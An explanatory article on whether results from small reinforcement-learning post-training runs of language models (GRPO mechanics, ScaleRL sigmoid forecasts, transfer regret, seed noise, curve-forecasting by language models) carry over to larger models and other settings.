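# Do results from small language model training runs carry over to larger models and different training settings?

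## What does a small training run measure, and what would it mean for the result to carry over?

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in building a large language model. Developers first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In RL post-training, they have the base model answer problems, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score often comes from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the last line of a solution with the known answer to a maths problem. Developers rely on this stage to train models that reason at length before answering and models that act as agents.

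Much of the published research on RL post-training uses small models and short runs. A researcher might compare two training methods on a proxy model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and recommend the better method for a target model twenty times as large. Such recommendations sometimes hold and sometimes fail, depending largely on exactly what the researcher claimed.

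Researchers use small training runs mainly because they cost less. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), Dang and Ngo trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a day on four A40 graphics processors (GPUs). The cost appendix of *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives figures for that run and for three other open projects, SimpleRL-Zoo, General-Reasoner and DeepScaleR. By contrast, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for one study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They put the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 100,000 GPU-hours.

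| Run | Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo | 1.5B | 96 (A40) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 7B | about 240 (H100) |
| General-Reasoner | 4B | about 1,536 (H100) |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 3,800 (A100) |
| Khatri and colleagues, one trial of a design choice | 8B | 3,500 to 4,000 (GB200) |
| Khatri and colleagues, one longer comparison run | 8B | 16,000 (GB200) |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8B | 100,000 (GB200) |
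| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 100,000 (H800) |

The runs in the table used different chips, so their GPU-hours are only roughly comparable. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* gives a rental price of $2.49 per H100-hour. At that rate, the General-Reasoner run costs about $3,800, and a run of 100,000 hours would cost about $250,000. Few groups can afford to try twenty variants of the larger run. A run can be small because the model is small or because the training is short, and findings from the two kinds can fail to carry over for different reasons. DeepScaleR's run used about forty times the GPU-hours of Dang and Ngo's, though the models were the same size.

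The hope that small training runs might predict the results of large ones comes from pre-training. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as model size, data and compute grow. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a researcher can fit a line to several small runs and extend it to estimate the result of a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their small runs that most extra compute should go into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this rule, finding that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to a training setting, the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run.

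RL has no rule as settled as that. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls an RL scaling law predictable if a trend measured at small budgets extrapolates to larger ones. It also points out that the trend depends on the base model and the problems as well as on compute, which makes this condition harder to meet. In RL, the model trains on answers it writes itself. Following one update from start to finish shows how this affects a small experiment.

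### One update of GRPO

Most of the runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. Each update starts with a batch of problems. The model writes n complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem, and n is the group size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 problems per update with 16 rollouts each, for a batch size of 512.

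The checker gives each rollout a reward r, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the rewards within the group, and computes for each rollout an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so even the sound steps in a solution that went wrong at the end get −0.58. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are correct. With four correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, and with only one correct,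 they would be +2.65 and −0.38.

The older method, PPO, needs an additional network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO saves memory by comparing each rollout with the others for the same problem instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs tend to use many more samples per problem because the method relies on this comparison.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the net effect of all this on the weights. The update for each problem is based on the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. With k correct answers out of n, this difference is multiplied by √(k(n − k)) / n, which is the standard deviation of the rewards. The multiplier is 0.433 for two correct answers out of eight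 and peaks at 0.5 for an even split. The result is exact for 0/1 rewards on the first step after sampling, but it leaves out two other parts of the objective.

One of these is clipping. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. For each token, GRPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage A is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2 times the old probability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a bound of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO therefore raises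 the upper limit to 1.28. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, reasoning that low values cut off the gradient from many tokens.

The other part is an optional KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The training program keeps a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the base model. It estimates the divergence between the current model and this copy, multiplies it by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the objective. For each token the estimate is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest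 model every 400 steps. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

"GRPO" therefore refers more to a family of methods than to a single recipe. Two runs with that label can differ in ε, in β, and in whether they divide by the standard deviation (a variant called Dr. GRPO does not). A reader needs to know which version a run used before judging whether its result carries over.

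### Which problems teach the model anything

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, except through the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. How often this happens follows from the model's pass rate on the problem, p, the chance that a single rollout is correct. The model samples its rollouts independently, so all n are correct with probability pⁿ and all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. No group can be both. The chance that the group is mixed, and gives a learning signal, is what remains:

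1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate p | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% or 95% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% or 90% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 25% or 75% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The group size hardly matters here at a pass rate of 50%, but at 5% the model learns from the problem in anywhere from a third of its attempts to nearly all of them, depending on the group size. Changing the group size, n, therefore also changes the effective set of training problems.

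Real problem sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. The formula predicts that a group of eight attempts would give no signal on 44% of the problems, and a group of 64 on 17%. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded answers gave 43%, so the formula describes the data well. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems silent at any group size because the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. That claim is slightly too strong, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts.

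The pass rate depends on both the model and the problem. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on the same maths problems with groups of eight. The 1.7-billion-parameter model produced mixed groups 45.8% of the time and the 4-billion one 53.4%, so the same settings gave the two models different amounts to learn from. The share of mixed groups also changes within a run. In the training that *DAPO* reports, the proportion of problems with only correct answers kept growing, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch had any effect. DAPO's fix, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. This requires extra generation, and Ellison and colleagues' version took 1.48 times as many groups per update.

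### What researchers log during a run

The most immediate measure is the reward, the average score on the current training batch. By itself, it is a poor basis for comparison because it depends on which problems the batch contains and a model may see the same problems several times. Researchers therefore also track the pass rate on problems held out of training. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 training steps.

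A related measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) gives the usual estimate for one problem, based on G sampled answers of which c are correct, as 1 − C(G − c, k) / C(G, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. For the model with two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. A run that makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes raises pass@1 a lot without changing pass@k at large k, so two papers that report "improvement" may be referring to different measures.

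Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. For one position, it is the sum of −q log q over all possible tokens, where q is each token's probability. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. Low entropy means that the rollouts in a group resemble one another and that the model explores little. *DAPO* reports that entropy collapsed quickly in its first GRPO runs. Cheng and colleagues also saw entropy collapse on easy problems, but on hard problems they found that an entropy bonus could make both entropy and response length explode.

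Response length is worth logging because models in RL training often learn to write longer solutions. It can also reveal that the experiment changed partway through. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that step, which no one could have predicted from the first 8,000 steps.

Finally, researchers measure drift from the base model, usually as KL divergence, which they can record even when the objective has no KL penalty. Some also track the share of unanimous groups, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats as a warning sign.

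### Five claims and how to test them

A researcher can use logs like these to make claims of very different strength. The strongest is a prediction of the target's **performance level**, such as a pass rate of 62%. The test is forecast error, the gap between the predicted and measured scores in percentage points. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), for example, predicted scores for three models without using RL results from those models, and missed by 1.4, 2.6 and 3.7 points. A 3.7-point error would be fine if RL raised the score by 40 points, but it would make the forecast useless if the gain were only 4 points.

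A claim about the **shape of the curve** might be that the pass rate climbs quickly and then flattens after a certain amount of compute, without specifying the exact pass rate. Forecast error can test this kind of claim too, but it is measured over a stretch of the curve instead of at a single endpoint. Researchers fit a formula to the early or small-scale points, then measure how far the later points fall from it. If the target starts ten points higher than the proxy, the level forecast fails but the shape may still be right, so it makes sense to let the starting point vary when testing shape across models.

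Often the researcher only wants the **best setting**, such as the learning rate to use. Here the natural test is transfer regret. Try all the options on the target, and compute

regret = (best score − score of the option the proxy chose) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of zero means that the option ranked first by the proxy is the target's best, and a regret of one means that it is the worst. The measure works for any proxy, not only for small models. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, use it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. When they chose settings by the lowest validation loss, which can be computed without any benchmark, the average regret on chat benchmarks was 0.62. Because the measure divides by the spread of scores, it does not show how far apart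 the options are. A regret of one is harmless if all the options score within half a point of each other. In their 4-billion-parameter experiments, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, enough for the best to win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses a more forgiving version, which takes the proxy's top k options and measures only how far the best of them falls short of the target's best option. This is close to how a team with money for a few large runs would choose.

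For a **ranking of methods** to carry over, only the order has to stay the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures this as 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's two ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) uses it to test whether a small model and a large one agree on which tasks are most vulnerable to forgetting, which happens when later training overwrites earlier learning. The two models agreed less well in medical and legal domains.

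A proxy can have a high rank correlation with the target and still lead to high regret. Suppose the proxy ranks five methods A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and on the target B scores 70, A 60, C 58, D 55 and E 50. Only the top two have swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.9. But picking A, the proxy's top choice, loses 10 points out of a possible 20, a regret of 0.5. Treating a preserved ranking as a weaker result than a preserved best setting is only a rule of thumb, because a perfectly preserved ranking of all the settings would also preserve the best one. The rule fits the usual case, in which the ranking covers a few methods that are far apart and the setting is one value among many close neighbours.

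The least demanding claim is about the **presence of a behaviour**, meaning only that it can occur. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, for example, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model re-examined its own steps. One can claim that RL can produce such behaviour without predicting how much of it will appear elsewhere. Researchers can test the claim by training again at another size or with another base model and looking for the behaviour. A few runs that show it are enough to establish that it can occur, but a run without it is much weaker evidence, because the behaviour may be rare or may need a longer run to develop.

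All of these tests depend on the small result being real. Runs that differ only in their random seed end at different scores, and the differences can be as large as the effect under study. In Ellison and colleagues' maths experiments with the smaller model, dynamic sampling averaged 0.385 and plain GRPO averaged 0.377, but the three plain GRPO runs ranged from 0.369 to 0.383. With only the first seed of each, the gap would have been 0.002. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration once, so some of the disagreement they report between model sizes may be seed noise. Repeating a run at the same scale is the easiest replication available, and it should come before any argument about larger models.

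### What may change between the small run and the large one

A longer run is the smallest change, since the model, problems and code stay the same. But later in a run, the model has mastered some problems, which no longer provide a training signal, and its entropy may have fallen. A larger model starts training with different pass rates. Switching model families, such as from Qwen to Llama, also changes the pre-training data and therefore which behaviors RL can strengthen.

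Other settings include the group size, the learning rate, the clipping range and the maximum answer length, which researchers often reduce to save money. Khatri and colleagues limited reasoning to 12,288 tokens in most of their experiments for speed, then checked that their forecasts still worked with a limit of 32,768. Other data can mean harder problems, a different subject, or a different way of scoring the answers.

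These changes interact, which is a reason to distrust any general verdict on proxies. Mahadik and colleagues chose DPO settings on one preference dataset and applied them to another, at five sizes of the same model. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the transfer regret was zero, meaning that no other setting they compared did better on the second dataset. The regret was 0.67 at 4 billion parameters, and at 8 and 14 billion the chosen setting was the worst of the nine compared. A team that checked only the smallest model would have concluded that changing the dataset does not matter.

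## Can the early part of a run predict the rest?

Small-scale results should be most likely to carry over within a single run, where only the length of training changes. A good forecast would save money by letting a team stop a poor run after a few thousand GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at such forecasts. They fitted a formula to the early part of several runs, then continued training to check whether the later scores matched its predictions.

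### The curve

The formula gives the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL starts and A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most the pass rate can improve during the run. The rest of the formula is the share of that improvement made so far. Cmid is the compute at which this share reaches one half, because the bracket equals 1 when C equals Cmid, whatever B is. B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that point. When plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens, which is why it is called a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve.

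To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches its midpoint at 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | C / Cmid | Share of the gain made, B = 2 | Pass rate, B = 2 | Pass rate, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/3 | 10% | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 50% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 80% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 99% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

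With B = 2, the run gains nine points in the 3,000 hours after the midpoint and less than six in the next 24,000. Khatri and colleagues' reading of a larger B as greater efficiency is correct past the midpoint, but the B = 1 run is ahead at 1,000 hours, so a researcher who stopped both runs there would pick the one that falls behind later. The invented values are close to those Khatri and colleagues estimated for their standard 8-billion-parameter run: a ceiling of 0.61, a B of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours.

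### The ScaleRL recipe and how its authors fitted the curve

The runs behind these estimates used a recipe called ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques. The 8B model first learned from written-out solutions, then trained by RL on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems. Each update used a batch of 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems. The runs used 64 GPUs to generate rollouts and another 16 to update the weights at the same time, so a rollout could come from a version of the model up to eight updates old.

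ScaleRL replaces GRPO's clipped objective with CISPO, which caps the weight on a token past the clip limit but still lets the token contribute to the update. The recipe also computes the model's final-layer outputs at 32-bit precision, because small numerical differences between the generation and training software distort the probability ratio ρ. It leaves unanimous groups out of the loss and permanently drops a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. If the model reasons for too long, the software inserts a sentence telling it that time is up and it should answer.

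The fit used scores on the 1,000 held-out problems. With sixteen answers to each, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points. Scores in a typical RL log are much noisier, which matters when comparing these forecasts with others.

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and Cmid together, so they searched a grid of 71 values of A from 0.450 to 0.800 and 100 values of Cmid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 pairs, they found the best B, and they kept the combination with the smallest squared error. The grid excludes any ceiling (A) above 0.80. This limit did no harm here, but it would hide the problem if the data could not determine the ceiling.

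They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. During that pass the score climbs quickly and almost in a straight line, though with less stable recipes it often stalls or jumps. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and it hardly mattered on their longest run, as the table below shows.

Pre-training researchers normally fit a power law, R = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried both formulas on the same 8B run, in which R levelled off near 0.65.

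| Formula | GPU-hours used in the fit | Estimated ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 |

A power law fitted early in a run overestimates the ceiling because it has no slow start. On a logarithmic axis, it is steepest at the beginning and then flattens. To match a stretch where the score is still climbing steadily, it has to flatten very gradually, which makes its ceiling much higher. Late in a run, the two formulas nearly agree. When C is much larger than Cmid, the fraction 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is close to 1 − (Cmid/C)^B, so the sigmoid is approximately A − (A − R0)Cmid^B / C^B, which is a power law with D = (A − R0)Cmid^B. Khatri and colleagues did recover the right ceiling from a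 power law when they used only the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, but a forecast is less useful that late in a run.

### What the forecasts got right

Khatri and colleagues report three main tests. In each, they fitted a curve to the early part of training and extended it to predict later scores. For an 8B run, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts, and it sends each token through only about 17 billion of its parameters. For a series of shorter 8B runs, they fitted the first 8,000 hours and extended the curves to 16,000. In all three tests, the later scores lay close to the extended curves. Refitting the curve to all 100,000 hours of the longest run changed its ceiling by only 0.01.

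*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* repeats the standard ScaleRL run three times to measure how much the estimated ceiling, A, varies by chance. The three estimates fell within 0.015 of their centre, so the paper uses 0.02 as the margin of error. Two recipes with estimated ceilings of 0.60 and 0.61 are therefore indistinguishable. Three runs are few for estimating a spread, but most RL papers give no such estimate.

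These forecasts succeeded, but the task was easier than "predicting a 100,000-hour run" suggests. The published values of A, B and Cmid show how far along each run was when the forecast began.

| Run | Fitted up to | Checked at | Share of total gain already made | Most the curve could still rise by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, batch size 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 4.3 points |
| 8B, batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 3.1 points |
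| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 5.7 points |

The last column assumes a starting pass rate of zero. The true figures are smaller, because a higher starting rate leaves less room for improvement. In the test that used the most compute, repeating the 50,000-hour score as the forecast would have been off by about three points at most. The sigmoid was more accurate and correctly showed the gains tapering off. But it forecast only the last small part of the improvement, and compute grew two- to threefold, whereas pre-training researchers hope to extrapolate over factors of a hundred or more.

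Changing the maximum answer length was a harder test. Raising the limit from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed early progress, with the curve's midpoint at 11,272 GPU-hours, but the fit at half the budget gave a ceiling of 0.645, against 0.61 for the shorter limit. The run with longer answers did overtake the other when Khatri and colleagues continued it, so picking the early leader would have been a mistake. They also trained one model on maths and code together, and the held-out scores for each subject stayed on their own curve.

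All of this assumes a fixed base model and fixed training problems, as Khatri and colleagues state next to the equation. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary from a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), says it is essential to reproduce the trends on other data. In Ai2's experience, an 8B model can learn to solve most Polaris-type problems from a simple set of example solutions. Harder problems might produce differently shaped curves. The commentary also describes the RL formula as less fundamental than the pre-training laws, and most useful for choosing which design to train longer on a given base model.

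### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

The difficulty follows from the formula. Long before the midpoint, C is much smaller than Cmid and the curve is approximately

R − R0 ≈ [(A − R0) / Cmid^B] × C^B

The scores then determine B and the quantity in square brackets, but they cannot determine A and Cmid separately, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early one. Around the midpoint, the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, with a slope of (A − R0) × B / 4 per unit of ln C. Scores from this stretch determine only the product of A − R0 and B, so a run with a low ceiling and a large B looks like a run with a high ceiling and a small B. Distinguishing the two requires scores from the part of the run where the curve bends towards its plateau.

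Runs with very different ceilings can look almost the same early on. The invented run from earlier has a ceiling of 60%. A second invented run also starts at 30% but has a ceiling of 80%, a B of 1.75 and a midpoint of 4,750 GPU-hours. Between 1,000 and 3,000 hours, the two never differ by more than half a percentage point, little more than the sampling error of one ScaleRL evaluation. The gap grows to 6 points at 6,000 hours and 18 points at 30,000 hours. A researcher with 3,000 hours of data could therefore get an excellent fit with either curve.

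Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem when training small language models to play chess. Most of their RL runs covered only the early part of the curve, and they concluded that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably from runs that stop before levelling off. They therefore dropped A and fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. This line has no ceiling and would pass 100% if extended far enough, so it can only describe the range of compute on which they fitted it.

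Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the line and the sigmoid in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO twice, once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fitted almost equally well, and the share of variance they explained (R²) never differed by more than 0.04 on any of the five benchmarks in either run.

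After step 200, the maths run stayed close to the straight line, but the run with added code flattened. The sigmoid tracked the flattening run better on two maths benchmarks and one planning benchmark, while the line overestimated its scores by a growing margin. The quality of the early fits had not shown whether a run would flatten.

Their estimated ceilings have the same weakness. For the maths run, the best-fitting ceiling was 100% on both MATH500, a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which the model scored 35.3% at step 200. The estimated midpoint on LiveCodeBench was more than a million GPU-hours. For the run with added code, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7%, so the first estimate left about 12 points to gain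 and the second about 1. Khatri and colleagues' grid stops at 80%, so it would have returned 80% for both maths-run ceilings, and a reader who saw only that number could have mistaken it for a measurement.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the good early fits. They prove that, in a simplified model where RL shifts probability between a fixed set of reasoning strategies, both formulas approximate the learning curve over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. Either formula will therefore fit any short stretch. A high R² on the fitted part is weak evidence that the formula is right beyond it, and papers that report only that R² have not tested a forecast.

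Other researchers have used the sigmoid more cautiously. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to write computer-checked proofs for 3,323 theorems, and fitted the sigmoid to the share of theorems it had proved at least once. When they discarded a random half of their data points, the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they treat smaller differences between methods with caution. Their score is easy to fit because it can never fall. Even so, they note that the true ceiling can't be observed, and they use the fitted one only to supplement long runs.

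In a conference talk about ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues summarized the practical lesson of their curves as "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" This is right if the ceiling is real, but before the curve bends, a low estimate of A may be only one of several that fit the data. A team about to abandon a recipe because of a low estimate could refit the curve with A fixed at higher values and see how much worse the fit becomes. If a ceiling of 0.75 fits about as well as one of 0.60, the team can't yet tell from the run whether the recipe's ceiling is low.

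### Runs that leave their curves

With A above R0, the sigmoid can only rise, so no choice of A, B and Cmid can describe an RL run that collapses. Khatri and colleagues saw runs collapse repeatedly. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO after about 6,000. Runs with another loss function, GSPO, sometimes diverged. They could recover the 8B model's runs by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but on Scout the instability came back after every restart.

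They traced much of the trouble to truncation. The model learns little from a rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer, so the useful part of the batch shrinks as the share of such rollouts rises. At a batch size of 768, runs in which 10 to 15% of rollouts hit the limit typically got worse and did not recover on their own. In the 8B ScaleRL runs, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training, and on Scout it never reached 2%. A team checking whether its forecast still applies would benefit from tracking this share, because a rise signals trouble that the pass rate alone may not show.

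Khatri and colleagues trained a recipe for longer only after it had proved stable in a run of 3,500 to 4,000 hours. The success rate of their forecasts therefore describes only recipes that had passed this first trial. It is weak evidence about an untested recipe, which might follow its curve to 8,000 hours and then become unstable.

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the sigmoid fitted most of the RL runs, using on average the first 71% of the points and keeping the rest as a check. For runs it did not fit, the paper uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. That is sensible for a table of results, but it means the same column mixes ceilings predicted by the sigmoid with scores the runs actually reached.

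### Held-out problems and outside benchmarks

The curves above mostly predict scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this measure, as pre-training researchers do, because they consider it the right one for studying predictability. People who use a model care more about other problems. On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the scores of the two longest ScaleRL runs rose steadily along with the held-out pass rate. But in runs with smaller batches, scores on outside problems stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising, so even a perfect forecast of the pass rate would have missed the stall. Khatri and colleagues report a correlation between held-out and outside scores but do not fully settle how the two are related.

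Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted their curves directly to outside benchmarks. When extended to up to twice the compute, the forecasts worked well for mathematics, which was the main subject of training, and for the average over benchmarks. They were less reliable for coding and planning. Single benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average, partly because of noise. *EdgeBench* (2026) also found averages more predictable when it fitted the sigmoid to AI agents that improve at a task over many hours of attempts, without any RL training. The curve matched the average over 134 tasks almost perfectly, and the error grew steadily as fewer tasks were averaged. The one benchmark a team cares about can therefore be unpredictable even when the average is predictable.

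Some abilities get worse during training. The maths run of Cheng, Huang and colleagues raised MATH500 from 75.5% to 87.4%. Over the same 200 steps, the score on a test of calling software tools in a fixed format fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Even on maths, whether a model improves depends on the measure. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from about 16% to 33%, while pass@1,024 fell from 90% to 83%, a decline that extrapolating pass@1 would not reveal.

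### Forecasts from other tools, including language models

To guess where a run will end, an experienced researcher uses the learning rate, the code and memories of similar runs as well as the curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 682 public training runs, 150 of them from a curated set of RL projects. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve and predicted its value at eight later points. The language models could also read the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

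The score compares each forecast's error with the error from repeating the last value seen. If a forecast misses by 0.05 on average and repeating the last value misses by 0.20, the error ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was only as accurate as repeating the last value, and a ratio above 1 means it was less accurate. The paper reports skill, which is 1 minus this ratio. The RL figures below leave out 17 runs whose curves stayed flat after the first 20%.

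| Forecaster | Error ratio, RL runs | Error ratio, pre-training and fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| LC-PFN | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Power-law fit | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.15 | 0.39 |

LC-PFN is a neural network trained on synthetic examples to extend learning curves, and its only input is the numbers in the curve. On the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, it nearly matches the best language models. On RL runs it removes 13% of the error, while Claude Opus 5 removes 43%, or 33% when given only the curve. The description of the experiment therefore accounts for about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too optimistic and tended to predict that rewards would keep rising. In about half of its forecasts, the predicted path went outside the range of values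 in the full run. All the runs are public, so some of the logs may have been in the language models' training data, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they would be on new runs.

Curve fitting looks much worse in these results than in the ScaleRL forecasts, but the forecasting tasks differed. Zhao and colleagues gave forecasters the first fifth of each run, while Khatri and colleagues used between a third and a half. Public RL logs usually record the training reward, and Zhao and colleagues note that its noise can be as large as the whole trend over the first 20% of a run. They also tested a power law, an exponential and a logarithmic line as their parametric formulas, but not the ScaleRL sigmoid. The two studies agree where they overlap. Giving LC-PFN half of each run instead of a fifth cut its error ratio on RL from 0.83 to 0.59, and leaving out the earliest stretch,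 as Khatri and colleagues advise, cut the ratio for a blend of the three formulas from 1.37 to 0.80. Neither change helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ordinary runs are even harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues also collected 232 community runs, 92 of them RL runs, that individuals and institutions had posted on the Hugging Face model-sharing site. On those 92, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other language models had error ratios between 0.96 and 1.04, which means they did about as well as repeating the last value. Sparse, noisy logs explain most of the drop in predictability across the community runs. When Zhao and colleagues thinned their curated curves to the same density and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap between curated and community runs in how well even the best curve, chosen with hindsight, could fit. A small team can act on this cheaply by scoring a fixed set of held-out problems often,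 instead of relying on the training reward.

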